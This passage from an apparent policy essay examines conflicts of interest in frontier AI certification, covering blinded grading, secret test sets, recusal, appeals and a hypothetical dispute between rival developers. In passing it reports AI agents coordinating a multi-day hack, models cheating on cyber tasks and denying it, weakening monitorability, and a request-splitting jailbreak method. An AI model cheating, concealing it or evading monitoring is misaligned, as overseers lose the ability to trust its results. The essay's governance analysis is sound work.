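| Setting the pass mark | Evidence of what is achievable | Puts the line between its own score and a rival's | A government answerable to a legislature |
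| Writing tests | Prompts, tools and known tricks | Builds the tests around its own products | Universities, evaluators, or several developers at once |
| Gaining access | Advice on what access testers need | Learns a rival's secrets or delays its launch | The evaluator's own staff, under confidentiality rules |
| Running tests | Advice on settings and methods | Tries harder to break a rival's model | A government institute or independent evaluator |
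| Grading | Explanations of technical points | Marks a rival's answers down | Outside experts and unrelated model graders |
| Deciding | Evidence only | Fails a rival in a close case | A panel with no stake in any developer |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of faults | Reports its rivals' faults but not its own | Users, researchers and incident investigators |

Competitors should be excluded most strictly from the steps where their bias is hardest to catch or correct later. Anyone can safely suggest tests or report faults, because an evaluator can repeat the work and throw out a misleading test or a false report. Setting the pass mark and making the final decision need the strictest separation. Nobody can prove a pass mark false, because it is a choice about how much risk to accept, and only an appeal can correct the decision, because it comes last.

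Choosing the pass mark also requires less technical skill than the expertise argument implies. A developer can explain how often a model helps with an attack, but it has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. It also finds that the UK has not yet defined its thresholds.

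Excluding competitors is not enough if one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency does both, using a classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities. The government then asks participating developers for early access to the models that meet it, for up to 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money.

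Adan and colleagues distinguish participants who set an evaluation's framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it, from those who contribute content within that framework, such as tasks or translations. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues see this as a problem for Kenya, which gained little power over the evaluation. The same limit would be an advantage when the contributor is a competitor, because it could share what it knows without controlling how anyone used it.

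In the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. An evaluator that tests OpenAI's model on Google's computers would therefore need a contract that barred Google from cutting off access midway or reading the results.

A developer can influence test-writing indirectly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. Meta owns a stake in Scale, which gives CAISSI good reason to have people without ties to Meta review the questions, though the stake is not evidence that DualChem favors Meta's models.

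Limiting how many tests each company can supply would also help. Suppose a model fails 5% of ordinary tests, and a competitor supplies 20 of the 100 tests in an evaluation, all aimed at faults it knows the model has. The model would fail about 24 tests. If each company could supply at most five, and ordinary tests replaced the other 15, the model would fail about ten. The limit should apply to the overall score and not to the investigation of individual faults, since one of the competitor's 20 tests might expose a catastrophic fault.

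The access step should exclude competitors almost entirely. OpenAI gave AISI material that would be very valuable to Anthropic, and few developers would be as open if a competitor's staff were present. Government institutes or private evaluators can run the tests, and there may soon be more private evaluators. CalMatters reported in October 2026 that California's governor had signed SB 813, the IVO bill mentioned earlier, and another law creating a registry of evaluators.

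Competitors can do the most good in monitoring after release, because they already study one another's products. However, when a competitor reports a problem, someone else should investigate it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation after the Hugging Face incident, by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, into how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. This work may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

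### Safeguards and what they cost

Recusal means that a person with a stake in a case takes no part in it. A strict version keeps the person out of the discussion and the vote, and withholds the case papers from them. Recusal works well when one member of a panel has an unusual tie to a case, but poorly when the conflict affects most of the members or most of the cases. If four developers sat on a nine-member board, a verdict on any frontier model could affect all four, so they would have to withdraw from nearly every case. They also couldn't vote on the pass mark, because it would apply to their own models.

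In 2026, Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. Recusal would surely not be enough if the chair of a standing certifier of frontier models worked for a developer.

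Another safeguard is to hide from graders which model produced an answer. A neutral clerk replaces each name with a random code, removes phrases such as "as a model trained by", and mixes in transcripts from other models so that graders don't know which one is up for certification. But every model has its own patterns of wording, layout and refusal, and the studies of self-preference described earlier suggest that model graders respond to familiar text even when the name is removed. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would help hide these patterns, but it could also remove the evidence, for example if the danger is how persuasive the answer is.

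The certifier can at least measure how well the disguise worked by asking graders to guess which model produced each transcript. With 100 transcripts spread evenly over five models, a grader guessing at random would get about 20 right. A grader who got 32 or more right was almost certainly recognizing something, because chance would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

Using graders from several model families limits how much any one of them can skew the result, especially if the certifier takes the middle score instead of the average. If three graders rate an answer's danger at 4, 5 and 9 out of 10, the average is 6 but the middle score is 5, and it stays 5 however high the third score is. In a dispute between two developers, the panel should exclude both companies' models. That leaves fewer strong graders, and those that remain may share a blind spot. Constantin (2026), in *Every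 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI caught all five models it examined cheating on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. If graders checked only whether each task succeeded, they might all mistake cheating for skill. People would still need to read some transcripts, particularly where the graders disagreed.

A secret test set stops developers from training a model on the questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government-run version, in which NIST grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. The questions become less secret with each use, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them. Suppose the holder has 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each evaluation. If it puts them back each time, a developer will have seen about 410 of the 1,000 after five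 evaluations. If it retires them instead, it will run out after ten evaluations. Outsiders also can't spot a badly written question in a test they can't see, so the holder should publish the questions it retires, except any that would help someone build a weapon. Developers could still contribute questions, provided that the holder didn't use a company's questions to test that company's models.

Back-checks were part of the package that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but they have to be frequent when there are few evaluations. If an evaluator slants five evaluations and each has a 10% chance of a back-check, the chance that a second team examines at least one is only 41%. Raising the chance of each back-check to 50% makes it 97%. The second team also needs access to the model, and its results will differ somewhat by chance, so both teams should agree beforehand how large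 a difference counts as a discrepancy. Repeating a dangerous test also means taking the same risk again, as AISI's ten bad runs show.

If a certifier publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether it treats similar models alike. The reasons should state the pass mark, the results, the product settings the evaluator used and any dissent on the panel. A full account of a dangerous fault could show people how to exploit it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore allow a redacted public version, which requires readers to trust whoever redacts it, with the complete report going to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

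Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An appeal goes further by having a different panel review the decision. It protects a developer from a mistaken or hostile verdict, but it takes time, and large companies can afford more appeals than small ones. If only the failed developer can appeal, the system will also tend to be lenient, because nobody will ask the second panel to overturn a mistaken pass. Independent researchers, and perhaps competitors, should be able to request a review of a pass if they bring new evidence.

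### Developer A finds a fault in developer B's model

In a hypothetical case, developer B plans to release a model in three weeks. A competitor, developer A, has tested a preview and found that the model will write working attack code if the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts. This worked in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%, while the published standard allows no more than 5%. However, A tested the model without the filters that B will include in the finished product, and the standard doesn't specify whether the limit applies with or without them.

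If A is the certifier, it can settle that question in its own favor. It decides that the limit applies to the model alone, compares 30% with 5%, and fails the model. Every number in its report is true, and A's staff may sincerely believe they were being careful. B asks for another test with the filters on, and A schedules it for the following month. B misses its launch date, customers hear that its model failed, and A learns in detail how B's filters work.

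Now suppose A can only submit evidence to a separate body. On the first day, A sends its prompts, settings and transcripts, with a statement of its interest in the outcome, and B receives a copy. The body has already ruled, for all developers, that the limit applies to the product as customers will use it. It assigns an evaluator with no ties to either company, which repeats the attack 200 times with the filters on. The evaluator mixes the transcripts with those of four other models, including A's, to hide which model produced them. Graders from unrelated model families score all the transcripts, and experts read the disputed ones.

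The attack succeeds four times in 200, or 2%. A product with a true rate of 5% would allow four or fewer successes only about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that B's product meets the standard. The attack succeeds six times against A's own model. B then has two days to correct factual errors, and on the twelfth day a panel passes B's model on condition that B does not sell it without the filters. Brundage and colleagues recommend conditions of this kind, under which a finding lapses once its assumptions no longer hold. The panel publishes its reasons but leaves out the exact prompts. A can still ask for a review if it finds a way around the filters.

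A's report was valuable even though the model passed, because without it the certificate might not have included that condition. The comparison has a different result if the filters do not work.

| Who decides | The filters stop the attack | The filters do not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Fails a model that meets the standard | Correctly fails the model at once |
| A capable separate body | Passes the model after 12 days, with a condition | Correctly fails the model after 12 days |
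| A separate body that cannot repeat the attack | Passes the model, perhaps without the condition | Passes a dangerous model |

A is the fastest judge of a real fault, and a weak public body is the worst. The body could reduce the risk of misjudging a fault by letting A's staff demonstrate the attack while its evaluator watches, and by answering A's report in writing. The 12-day delay does little harm if B has to wait for the decision before release. Without legal power to make B wait, the body could reach its decision after the dangerous model was already on sale. The House of Commons committee found that the UK lacks such a power.

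A competitor could also abuse this procedure by sending dozens of weak reports just before every launch. The body could track how many of each developer's reports it had confirmed, and investigate reports from unreliable developers last unless the alleged danger was severe.

### When the public tester has a conflict

Government testers do not compete with AI developers, but they answer to politicians who may care which companies succeed. ABC News, citing two unnamed former officials, reported in November 2026 that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The center had also stopped publishing its research. It has had no permanent leader since its director resigned in July, and that director's predecessor had lasted only days. Critics worry that the center might change or tone down its findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closer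 ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. The report does not identify any finding that officials changed, but outsiders can't check unpublished findings for changes.

National interest could bias results too. The White House wants continued American leadership in AI, so a tester under its influence might be too lenient with American models and too harsh with Chinese ones. Britain has fewer frontier developers to protect, but AISI is part of a government department and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. AISI also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with American companies.

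In the earlier decision rule, a government's wish for a national company to succeed works like R, the loss from failing a client, and its wish for a foreign company to fail works like G. Either could be larger than a competitor's commercial stake. A public body is therefore not automatically neutral, and replacing a biased competitor with a politically controlled office might make the verdicts worse.

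Still, a government can reduce its own conflicts more easily than a developer can stop competing. It can give the head of the institute a fixed term, guarantee the budget for several years, require publication by law, and separate testing from enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes that AISI become independent but not a regulator, because regulatory power would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help the industry develop standards and does not seek to mandate them. Another authority would then have to make the binding decisions, and it would need enough technical staff to understand AISI's results.

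Having a second country's institute repeat the most important tests would also help, since American and British officials are unlikely to want to protect all the same companies. CAISI and AISI have already worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The two governments are close allies, though, and might be equally reluctant to criticize a company that supplies both of them.

Competitors can also help keep a public tester honest. If the tester ignored a sound report from developer A about a fault in developer B's system because ministers wanted B to succeed, A would have the evidence, the expertise and a strong commercial reason to object. A could ask for a review and publish its findings once B had fixed the fault or enough time had passed.
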